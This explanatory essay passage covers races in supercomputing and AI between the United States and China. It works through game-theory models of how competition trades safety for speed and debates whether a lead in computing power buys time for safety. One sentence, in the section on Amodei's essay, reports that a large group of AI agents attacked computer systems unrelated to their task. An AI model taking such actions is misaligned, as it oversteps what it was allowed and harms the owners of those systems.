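China's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2 with tens of thousands of Intel processors and planned to upgrade it to about 100 petaflops with newer ones. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to supply them, and then refused to grant one. In February 2015 the department also restricted sales to the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres, saying that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were believed to be used in "nuclear explosive activities". The US government also cited potential Chinese military use when it introduced AI chip controls seven years later.

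The refusal delayed the upgrade. The university replaced the Intel parts with its own accelerator, and the improved Tianhe-2 did not appear in the rankings until 2018, with 61 petaflops. But in June 2016 another Chinese team took first place with TaihuLight, whose processors were designed in China.

Work on TaihuLight's processor probably began before the American ban, although many people concluded that the ban had created a Chinese rival to Intel. Sixteen months is too short to design a new processor, build 40,000 of them and assemble a supercomputer, and the same family of chips had already powered a Chinese machine in 2011. The ban probably had more effect on later developments, because it showed Chinese officials that American suppliers could be cut off at any time.

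In July 2015, President Obama signed an executive order creating the National Strategic Computing Initiative. Its first objective was a machine about 100 times as powerful as the 10-petaflop systems then in use, or roughly one EFLOPS. The order mentioned American leadership but not China. American laboratories had held planning meetings for such a machine since 2007, and the government had ordered the Summit supercomputer in 2014. The order mainly gave this existing work a higher priority, since an executive order can't provide money by itself.

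TaihuLight had a more visible effect. In September 2016 the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy held a meeting of experts, who concluded that China had nearly caught up and that the United States would lose its lead without more investment. China was already aiming to reach one EFLOPS by 2020. That December, the managers of the American project moved the date for their first machine of that speed from 2023 to 2021.

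### Did the contest make supercomputers faster?

Spending certainly rose. Contracts for Summit, its sister machine Sierra and the first version of a third machine, Aurora, totalled about $525 million in 2014 and 2015. Contracts for the next three, Frontier, El Capitan and a redesigned Aurora, totalled about $1.7 billion. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, since each generation of machines was larger than the last, but the laboratories had been asking for the money for years before China took the lead.

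The new schedule is the best evidence that rivalry made a technology arrive earlier. Frontier passed one EFLOPS in May 2022, months after the revised date but about a year before the old one. China probably reached that speed first. Outside researchers learned that two Chinese machines had done so in 2021, although China never submitted them to the TOP500.

The contest looks less impressive against the longer trend. From 1993 to 2013, the speed of the top machine grew by about 94% a year. From Tianhe-2 to Frontier, it grew by about 47% a year, or about 55% if the Chinese machines of 2021 are counted. At the earlier rate, the list would have had a one-EFLOPS machine by the summer of 2018. Growth slowed because each generation of chips brought smaller gains and the machines were using as much electricity as a small town. It might have been slower still without the rivalry, but a year's gain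 on a schedule that had already slipped is small compared with the effect of these physical and financial limits.

The competition for first place also sometimes rewarded speed on the official test over speed on scientific work. TaihuLight was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on that test but slower on HPCG, which more closely resembles many scientific programs. Its processors couldn't fetch data fast enough to keep up with their calculations.

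Nothing in the public record shows that either country became less careful about safety. It is hard to say what that would have meant for a supercomputer, which runs scientists' programs in a laboratory. American laboratories even use these machines to check that old nuclear weapons remain safe and reliable without exploding one. But the contest did make both sides less open. Washington restricted more Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2019 and 2021, and China stopped reporting its best machines, perhaps to avoid further restrictions. The machines were therefore harder to count in 2022 than in 2013, which would have been a problem for anyone who wanted the two governments to agree on limits.

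### Targets that nobody answered

These two cases became well known because a rival responded, so judging from them alone would overstate how often rivals respond.

At least three computing programmes seem to have drawn no comparable reply. In 1992 Japan's trade ministry began another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, which worked partly on neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's models. Its funding was similar in scale to the Fifth Generation project's, but the United States launched nothing like Strategic Computing in response and cooperated with Japan on part of the work. In March 2015 India approved a National Supercomputing Mission of 45 billion rupees (about $730 million) to install more than 70 machines. Neither the United States nor China appears to have changed its plans in response. The United States also made no clear reply to China's target of 300 EFLOPS, published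 in 2021.

A government seems more likely to respond when its rival has already beaten it at something similar. By 1982 Japan had overtaken American memory chip makers, and by 2016 China had a working supercomputer with its own processors. By 1992 the Fifth Generation project's poor results and the collapse of Japan's stock market had made a new Japanese plan much less frightening. India had never held first place. China's 300 EFLOPS target doesn't fit this explanation well, since China was by then the rival Washington feared most, but a goal that included ordinary servers may have caused little alarm. Five cases are too few to establish a rule.

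In the 1980s, a government programme of $100 million a year could change what American AI researchers worked on. Private companies now spend hundreds of times that amount on American data centres, so government money would add proportionally less.

These earlier contests are least useful as a guide to safety. A Fifth Generation computer or a supercomputer that performed badly would have disappointed its owner, but it could not copy itself, break into other systems or help to build a more capable successor. No developer in either contest had to choose between testing a system for another six months and releasing it before a foreign rival did. AI developers do face that choice, so the lack of evidence that the earlier contests made developers less cautious offers little reassurance about AI.

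## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to study the choice between more testing and an earlier release. They specify what each competitor wants, knows and can do, then work out which choices would be in its interest. This can show which conditions would make rivals less careful, but not how often real developers face those conditions. Most of the numbers in the models are assumptions.

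### Why a developer may trade safety for speed

A developer that takes a shortcut gets all the benefit of finishing earlier but bears only part of the added risk. Suppose three companies compete for a market worth $50 billion to whoever leads it, and each would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. If one company skips a round of tests, its chance of leading rises by 4 percentage points, which is worth $2 billion on average. The chance of a catastrophe also rises by 1 percentage point, which costs the company $1 billion on average. The company skips the tests because its expected gain is larger than its expected loss.

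The other two companies face the same choice. If all three skip the tests, no company's chance of leading changes, but a catastrophe becomes 3 percentage points more likely and each company is $3 billion worse off. People outside the companies also lose, and no company counted those losses when deciding.

In this example, the prize goes to whichever company is ahead, so one company's gain is another's loss. Each company also ignores most of the harm its own haste could do, because the others share the danger. The same reasoning applies to countries if each government badly wants to beat its rival and a catastrophe would hurt both.

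### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team.

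Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a loser values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values the other's success at half its own. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it slightly less than a 20% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome it values at half its own success, which is worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking.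 The leader has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, and if its lead were only 0.1, that chance would be 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more. The table applies their formulas to two teams in two cases. Under fierce rivalry, enmity is 1 and the teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the gain from dropping all precautions. Under milder rivalry, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities can differ by at most half that gain.

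| What each team knows | Disaster risk, fierce rivalry, capability matters more | Disaster risk, milder rivalry, capability matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether a shortcut would change the result, so it takes fewer shortcuts. It depends on the case whether the race is safer when teams know only their own capability or everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the race is most dangerous when both teams are weak. Teams that know everyone's capability take big risks when they are closely matched, even if both are strong.

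More competitors usually make things worse. In the case of fierce rivalry, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% even when nobody knows anything. (With five teams, private information can make a larger field safer if capability matters enough, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.)

Sharing the prize reduces the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by each team to give away part of the winnings. If two teams each pledged half to causes they valued as highly as their own success, the effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. In the fierce case where everyone knows everything, the risk would fall from 42% to 23%, even if neither team learned anything new about safety, because both would have less to gain from winning.

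### Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't slow down on condition that its rival does the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. Each firm can race (develop at full speed), pace (slow down so that safety work can keep up) or pause completely.

The model treats safety as a threshold that rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI is below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time given that none has occurred yet. The hazard can grow as capability rises further above the threshold. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a catastrophe permanently ends both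 firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh found three possible outcomes. To see why, suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10% a year. Suppose also that, at full speed, safety rises half as fast as capability, and that the hazard is the same no matter how far capability is ahead of safety.

- If the hazard is below 5% a year, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. When both firms switch from pacing to racing, each one's profit grows 5 percentage points faster, 10 from its own extra progress minus 5 from its rival's. That is worth more than the danger costs them.
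- If the hazard is between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable. The firms would prefer to pace together. But a firm that expects its rival to race anyway would lose 10 points of growth by slowing, and the danger it avoided would be smaller than that.
- If the hazard is above 10%, only pacing is stable. Even against a rival that always races, a leader at the safety threshold gains by slowing down for a while.

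Firms in this model are therefore more likely to race when AI is less dangerous, so a lower hazard can lead to a higher overall risk. At a hazard of 4% a year, they would race and face about a 55% chance of catastrophe over 20 years. A hazard of 12% a year could lead them to pace along the safety threshold, where they would face no danger. Their choice also depends on when they start. If capability is already too far above the threshold, firms would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they race even under the strategy that would otherwise lead them to pace.

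Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a new AI system only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag, so a firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead it can keep permanently, even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher. With the numbers above, and if firms discount later profits at 15% a year, pacing is sustainable with a lag of up to about six years at a hazard of 7.5%, but only about one year at 5.5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed inside companies could shorten the lag. Their assumption that hidden systems create no danger until deployment is optimistic, since a system could also do harm inside the company that built it.

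Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never restart, gives a similar warning. If news about a rival travels slowly enough, neither firm can expect the other to stop in time, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster in every equilibrium.

The players in both models are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The most doubtful part of that comparison is the loss from a catastrophe. In the model, a firm loses only its future profits. Governments would presumably also count harm to their citizens, which should make pacing easier. But a company can admit an evaluator more easily than either government can admit the other's inspectors.

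### Gan's estimate of how much faster labs race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much faster competing AI labs go than they would if they followed a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Safety research makes later systems less dangerous, so taking longer usually reduces the total risk.

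In the table, the common rule is the single research share that would be best for the three labs' combined profits.

| Case | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
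| Prize depends half as much on speed | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Prize depends twice as much on speed | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan explains the gap between 18 and 69 months by asking how much safer another month must make the world before a lab accepts the delay. Under a common rule, the month must lower the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving profits later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Shared danger accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, since each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and the prize accounts for the other 7.5.

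The chance of catastrophe is harder to divide between the two forces, because each makes the other worse. If the prize stops depending on speed, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and ending the prize's dependence on speed afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the improvement. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, so shared danger matters more than the prize.

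These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by AI Futures Project, and Gan chose how strongly the prize depends on speed so that the labs would race at exactly that pace. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to hurry must be if labs race, and how slowly they would go without it, but not whether they will race.

The model's result of 69 months depends on strong assumptions. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so by the end of the period they have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. This is why they can finish while spending only 0.06% of it on research. Another assumption is that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard of all later systems by almost two-thirds. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow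 them down.

Gan's explanation of racing fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no prize then makes 50% research a stable choice. It also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10%, although they didn't cover this exact scenario. At such low risks, impatience and shared danger would be enough to make labs race at least as fast without any prize for speed.

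### Audits, restraint by one lab and open research

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement under which AI companies accept safety audits but no speed limit. In the model, audits don't slow the race because each lab still gains as much as before from finishing early.

Audits can still reduce the danger. If they led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer technology makes speed less dangerous. Under a common rule with the same share of compute for safety research, the chance would be about 4%. Gan's model covers only the effect of more or better safety research, not an auditor who finds a dangerous flaw and persuades a company to delay a release.

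One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as if the rule applied to all three.

If every lab published every finding immediately, open research would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the others, so each would have to account for all the danger it added. In practice, labs publish late and keep much of their work private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read everything published.

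### More computing power against more reason to hurry

A national target might add compute or make competitors more eager to win, and Gan's model makes it possible to compare these effects. In the model, the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. China's 2023 plan aimed to increase computing power by about half. If every lab in the model had 50% more compute and used the same share of it for research, research would be about 22% faster (a factor of √1.5). The takeoff would last 15.8 months instead of 18.

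The effect of a target alone would be smaller. In the hypothetical case where it raises China's 2030 total from 8,000 to 9,800 EFLOPS, Chinese labs that got their full share would go about 11% faster, and an 18-month takeoff would be about one month shorter. While American labs are ahead, this speedup would mainly shorten China's lag.

Even these gains disappear if the labs can change how they divide their compute. With 1.5 times as much compute, each lab could keep its old pace by cutting research from 50% of the total to 33%. Gan's equations imply that it would do so and use the extra compute to serve customers. At the old pace, the gain from going faster already didn't justify the danger, and more chips change neither the gain nor the danger.

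This result depends on the labs having compute to spare. In the model, each lab uses half its compute for something other than capability research and gains nothing from that half. A developer that already uses all the compute it can for research would use new chips to do more research and go faster. Chinese developers, who are short of good chips, may be closer to that situation than American ones.

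Changing how much the prize depends on speed has a larger effect. Halving that dependence would lengthen the takeoff by more than 11 months, to 29.4 months. Doubling it would shorten the takeoff to 14.6 months, and the takeoff would be shorter still if the labs weren't already spending all the compute they could on research. Gan picked these changes for illustration, so they don't show how much any real event would alter the prize.

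In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a different conclusion about resources. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms. The effect on risk reverses at the number above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. If their assumptions are closer to the truth than Gan's, new chips can speed up AI without changing anyone's incentives, but they don't necessarily make it more dangerous.

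### When countries would choose to stop

In some models, the players are governments. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) treats the path to AGI as a series of choices by the United States and China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two rival states would each find it in their own interest to stop developing superintelligence.

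In Armstrong's model, a disaster can't be worth less than zero, and losing to a rival can be just as bad. Roussel and colleagues instead let a catastrophe do several times as much harm as victory does good. They also replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

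A simplified version shows how a moratorium can serve both states. Suppose they are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. A safe victory is worth 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely later, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause has an 85% chance of victory and a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is worth −1, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the state races. If a catastrophe is worth −3, racing is worth 0.40, so the state keeps the pause. The two options are equal when a catastrophe is worth about −2.3. If the loser still got benefits worth 0.3, they would be equal at about −1.3.

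But if the other state is already racing, pausing in this simplified case would lose a state the prize without reducing the 15% risk, so it races however terrible the catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise concludes that even a very large shared catastrophe doesn't deter the players in a race to AGI.

The full model by Roussel and colleagues has four possible situations. Both states may prefer to race, or both may prefer to pause whatever the other does. Both may want a pause but need to trust each other to keep it, as in the simplified case. Or the leading state may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind it races to catch up. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, while a nearly equal race makes it less attractive.

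Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Their model leaves out how each state would check that the other had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes such checks and finds that growing compute shortens the time available to respond to a secret breakthrough.

### What a published target tells a rival

A national computing target can change a rival's beliefs long before it changes the supply of chips. It might make the rival more afraid of losing, or less uncertain about what the other country is doing. Whether less uncertainty is good depends on which model is closest to the truth.

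*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong's model to two states and adds luck. A measure called decisiveness determines how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. If decisiveness is very high, even the smallest lead is enough to win, as in Armstrong's model. If it is zero, the race is a coin toss, and neither state gains by cutting corners on safety.

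Adding luck to the model changes how information affects safety. In one example with strong enmity, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a state whose lead equals a tenth of the full range of safety precautions wins about 65% of the time. Below 6, public knowledge is safer, because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and this outweighs the extra danger when they are close. As in Armstrong's model, states that know neither side's capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own.

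Openness about capability is most dangerous if a small lead in AI would decide the contest, as it might in an intelligence explosion. Openness should make the race safer if rivals can copy each other within months and nobody wins permanently.

Fudenberg and Koh give a further reason for openness. Firms in their model can react to what they learn, so a firm that expects its rival to notice a sprint quickly has less reason to start one. In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, each side chooses its safety level once, so a rival's knowledge can't deter either side from breaking a promise to slow down. The disagreement is partly about whether rivals have made such a promise. If they haven't, knowing that a competitor is close behind may only increase the pressure to race.

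A target gives a rival less information than any of these models assume, because it shows what a government hopes to have in several years, not how good the country's AI is now. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a similarly hard-to-check boast from 1957, when Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials already feared that they were behind, and the United States built more missiles instead of giving up. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

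The Sputnik launch in the same year was different because it proved what the Soviet Union could do. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it as an example of public information between close rivals. It also led the United States to hurry. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. The missile case is also better evidence for the claim that fear leads to more building than for the claim that fear leads to less safety.

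China's 2030 target could make Americans think their lead is either smaller or larger than they had believed. Someone who reads only that China plans a sixfold increase may conclude that it is about to catch up, while someone who compares the target with Nvidia's output may conclude that China expects to remain far behind. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader that knows it has a large lead can take more safety precautions.

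Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the trailing country is only moderately hostile or not very capable, it holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If it is highly hostile and close behind, it may cut corners on safety to overtake, and in that case catching up can lower the shared risk. Extra Chinese compute could therefore make the race more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile the two governments are and how far apart they start.

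In Gan's model, a national target would speed up labs through fear only if it increased what they gain by finishing first. A Chinese plan for data centres doesn't make American customers more loyal to whichever company releases a product first. It could increase that gain indirectly if Washington responded by giving large contracts to the leading company or by dropping a rule that would have kept all the companies at the same pace. Publishing more exact chip figures would do little to help the two countries coordinate their pace, because the most important secret in Fudenberg and Koh's model is how capable the undeployed systems are, which a count of chips doesn't show.

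## Whether a lead in computing power buys time for safety

Many people who worry about unsafe AI want the United States to keep far more computing power than China. They reason that a developer with a rival close behind can't afford six more months of testing, but one with a long lead can. Their argument has three premises:

1. Computing power largely determines who is ahead in AI.
2. A country that is far enough ahead can slow down and stay ahead.
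3. It will use the extra time to make AI safer.

If all of this is true, a Chinese computing target makes AI more dangerous by reducing the American lead, and export controls make it safer by extending that lead. But if those in the lead don't use the extra time for safety, a longer lead only helps their country win the race.

### The case for a lead

Rendall and colleagues discuss an early version of the argument, made by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In 2024 he wrote that the United States should compete hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead, for example by doing extra safety work once AI began to improve itself quickly. Washington would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

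In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it well.

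The essay proposes three steps: each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says coordinated pacing would not take away the United States' lead or its companies' commercial advantage. The second step therefore depends on the lead, because democracies can slow down together only as much as their lead over China allows.

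In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He outlines a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. He also supports talks with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

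Export controls matter so much in this plan because governments can withhold chips more easily than any other part of AI. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing advanced models and credits the controls with defending the democratic lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but some of them agree with it. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had no obvious reason to persuade Washington that its controls worked, yet he said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

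### Is computing power what keeps a country ahead?

Chips clearly help, but the United States has about seven times China's computing power and its best models are only months ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures date from 2025 or earlier, and a percentage gap can shrink because both countries' models are approaching the maximum score on a test. Still, the figures fit the other evidence that knowledge spreads between countries much faster than chips do.

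Supporters of a lead can reply that a few months matter more when AI is advancing quickly, since the leader makes more progress each month. That may be true of a contest to reach one powerful technology, but it is less clear for national power in general, because a slightly better model doesn't obviously outweigh factories, energy, engineers and alliances. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long.

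The controls also leak. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that America must win the AI race, but that smuggling and loopholes appear to have let through vast quantities of advanced American AI technology. The lead that the controls are supposed to protect may therefore be smaller than the rules suggest.

### How long the leader could stop

A country that is six months behind might need more than six months to catch up if the leader stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calls this period the catch-up time. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and must rely more on its own research, which is slower.

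If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the follower's initial rate of progress from copying divided by its rate from its own research. For example, if copying closes 13% of the gap a month and is initially 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, a follower that had been keeping pace six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

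The 12-month figure is an assumption. AI Futures Project proposed it, and Gan chose the amount of copying to match it. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, 81% of the follower's initial progress has to come from copying, a share that nobody has measured for China.

The table shows what happens when a follower that is six months behind relies less on copying. The second column converts the follower's research speed into computing power, using the model's rule that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed.

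| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Compute needed for that speed, compared with the leader's | Initial progress from copying | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 50% | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 4.4 months |

With equal computing power, the follower catches up in 4.4 months even though it copies nothing. It takes less than six months because it now has more chips than the leader had when the leader made the same progress.

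China has about a seventh of America's computing power, far more than the 2% in Gan's main case. If its researchers used their chips as productively as Americans do, their research would run at about 38% of the American speed, and the catch-up time would be about eight months. Weaker chips and software would lengthen that time. The 12-month figure may therefore overstate the leader's advantage, although national totals are only a rough guide to what one developer can use.

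In the same model, export controls that cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the rate of copying lengthens it to 14.9. Protecting algorithms could therefore delay the follower more than restricting chips, though Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be.

A Chinese target would slightly reduce the American margin. If the target made Chinese research about 11% faster, as in the hypothetical case where China has 9,800 EFLOPS instead of 8,000, Gan's formula implies that the margin would shrink by about 18 days.

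### Slowing down while the rival keeps racing

In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, but 29% if the leader uses its margin to stop for 12 months and do safety research. This result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening against the other's programme. If the follower instead carries on and runs its own risks, the leader's pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

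The case for a lead is incomplete. An American pause makes American AI safer, but it does little about Chinese AI unless the United States can later persuade or force China to be careful too. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner expected the United States to do this. It would have to build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it without unacceptable losses.

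A leader can also slow down too much. The common rule from Gan's model of three labs puts just 0.06% of compute into capability research. If the leader followed that rule while a foreign rival raced, it would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until it finishes, it would have to devote at least 0.85%.

Some slowdown rules lower risk at home but raise it worldwide. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk, which makes developers slow down whenever the danger gets too high. The ceiling cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but with the follower racing, the worldwide chance rises from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes researchers use older models has a similar effect, raising worldwide risk to 87%.

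Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable. This gives the follower, which has done only half as much safety research, time to reach the same dangerous level. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader always puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, the worldwide chance is 41%.

The warning about late slowdowns also depends on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger. Without that assumption, the worldwide chance is 99% when nobody slows down, and neither rule raises it. The warning could still matter for the speed limits Amodei proposes on self-improving AI, which would presumably also take effect late.

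### Would the leader spend its margin on safety?

A national lead is shared by companies that compete with each other. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic can't use a six-month US lead over China for safety work without falling behind OpenAI. This is why Amodei wants companies to coordinate, and why some of that coordination needs government help.

For a lead to buy time for safety, the government would also have to want to slow down. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has proclaimed a goal of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. President Trump has also cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

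Companies have mixed motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leading company. Embedded evaluators would partly address this, since outsiders could check whether the leader was keeping its promises. Amodei also concedes that although a leading company can do more to move its rivals toward better safety practices, being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

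The wish for a lead can also become an argument against safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the extra speed helps national security more than it harms it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium, which didn't become law, warned that the United States would lose to China without it.

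Abiri's case against a lasting lead is strong, given how quickly Chinese developers have followed American ones. The claim that good rules can speed up innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. A carmaker that invents a cleaner engine has a better product to sell, but a three-month wait for a safety test mostly just delays an AI developer. Rules that require such tests may still be worth having, even though they slow companies down.

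Short AI leads are also a problem for supporters of pacing. If a lead lasts only months, sacrificing safety to gain one makes little sense, but the leader has only months to work on safety. Getting the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would then require China's cooperation.

### How a large lead looks to the country behind

China has more to fear as the American lead widens. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose. Either country might start a war to stop the other from winning. Or both might build AI that no one can control, because racing leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation on it harder.

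A larger lead most directly increases the danger of war. States have fought preventive wars when they expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this would happen here, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a country with nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips, could turn an AI dispute into a military one. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they would win.

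Bauschard raises the related problem that AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength might also be too powerful for the United States to control.

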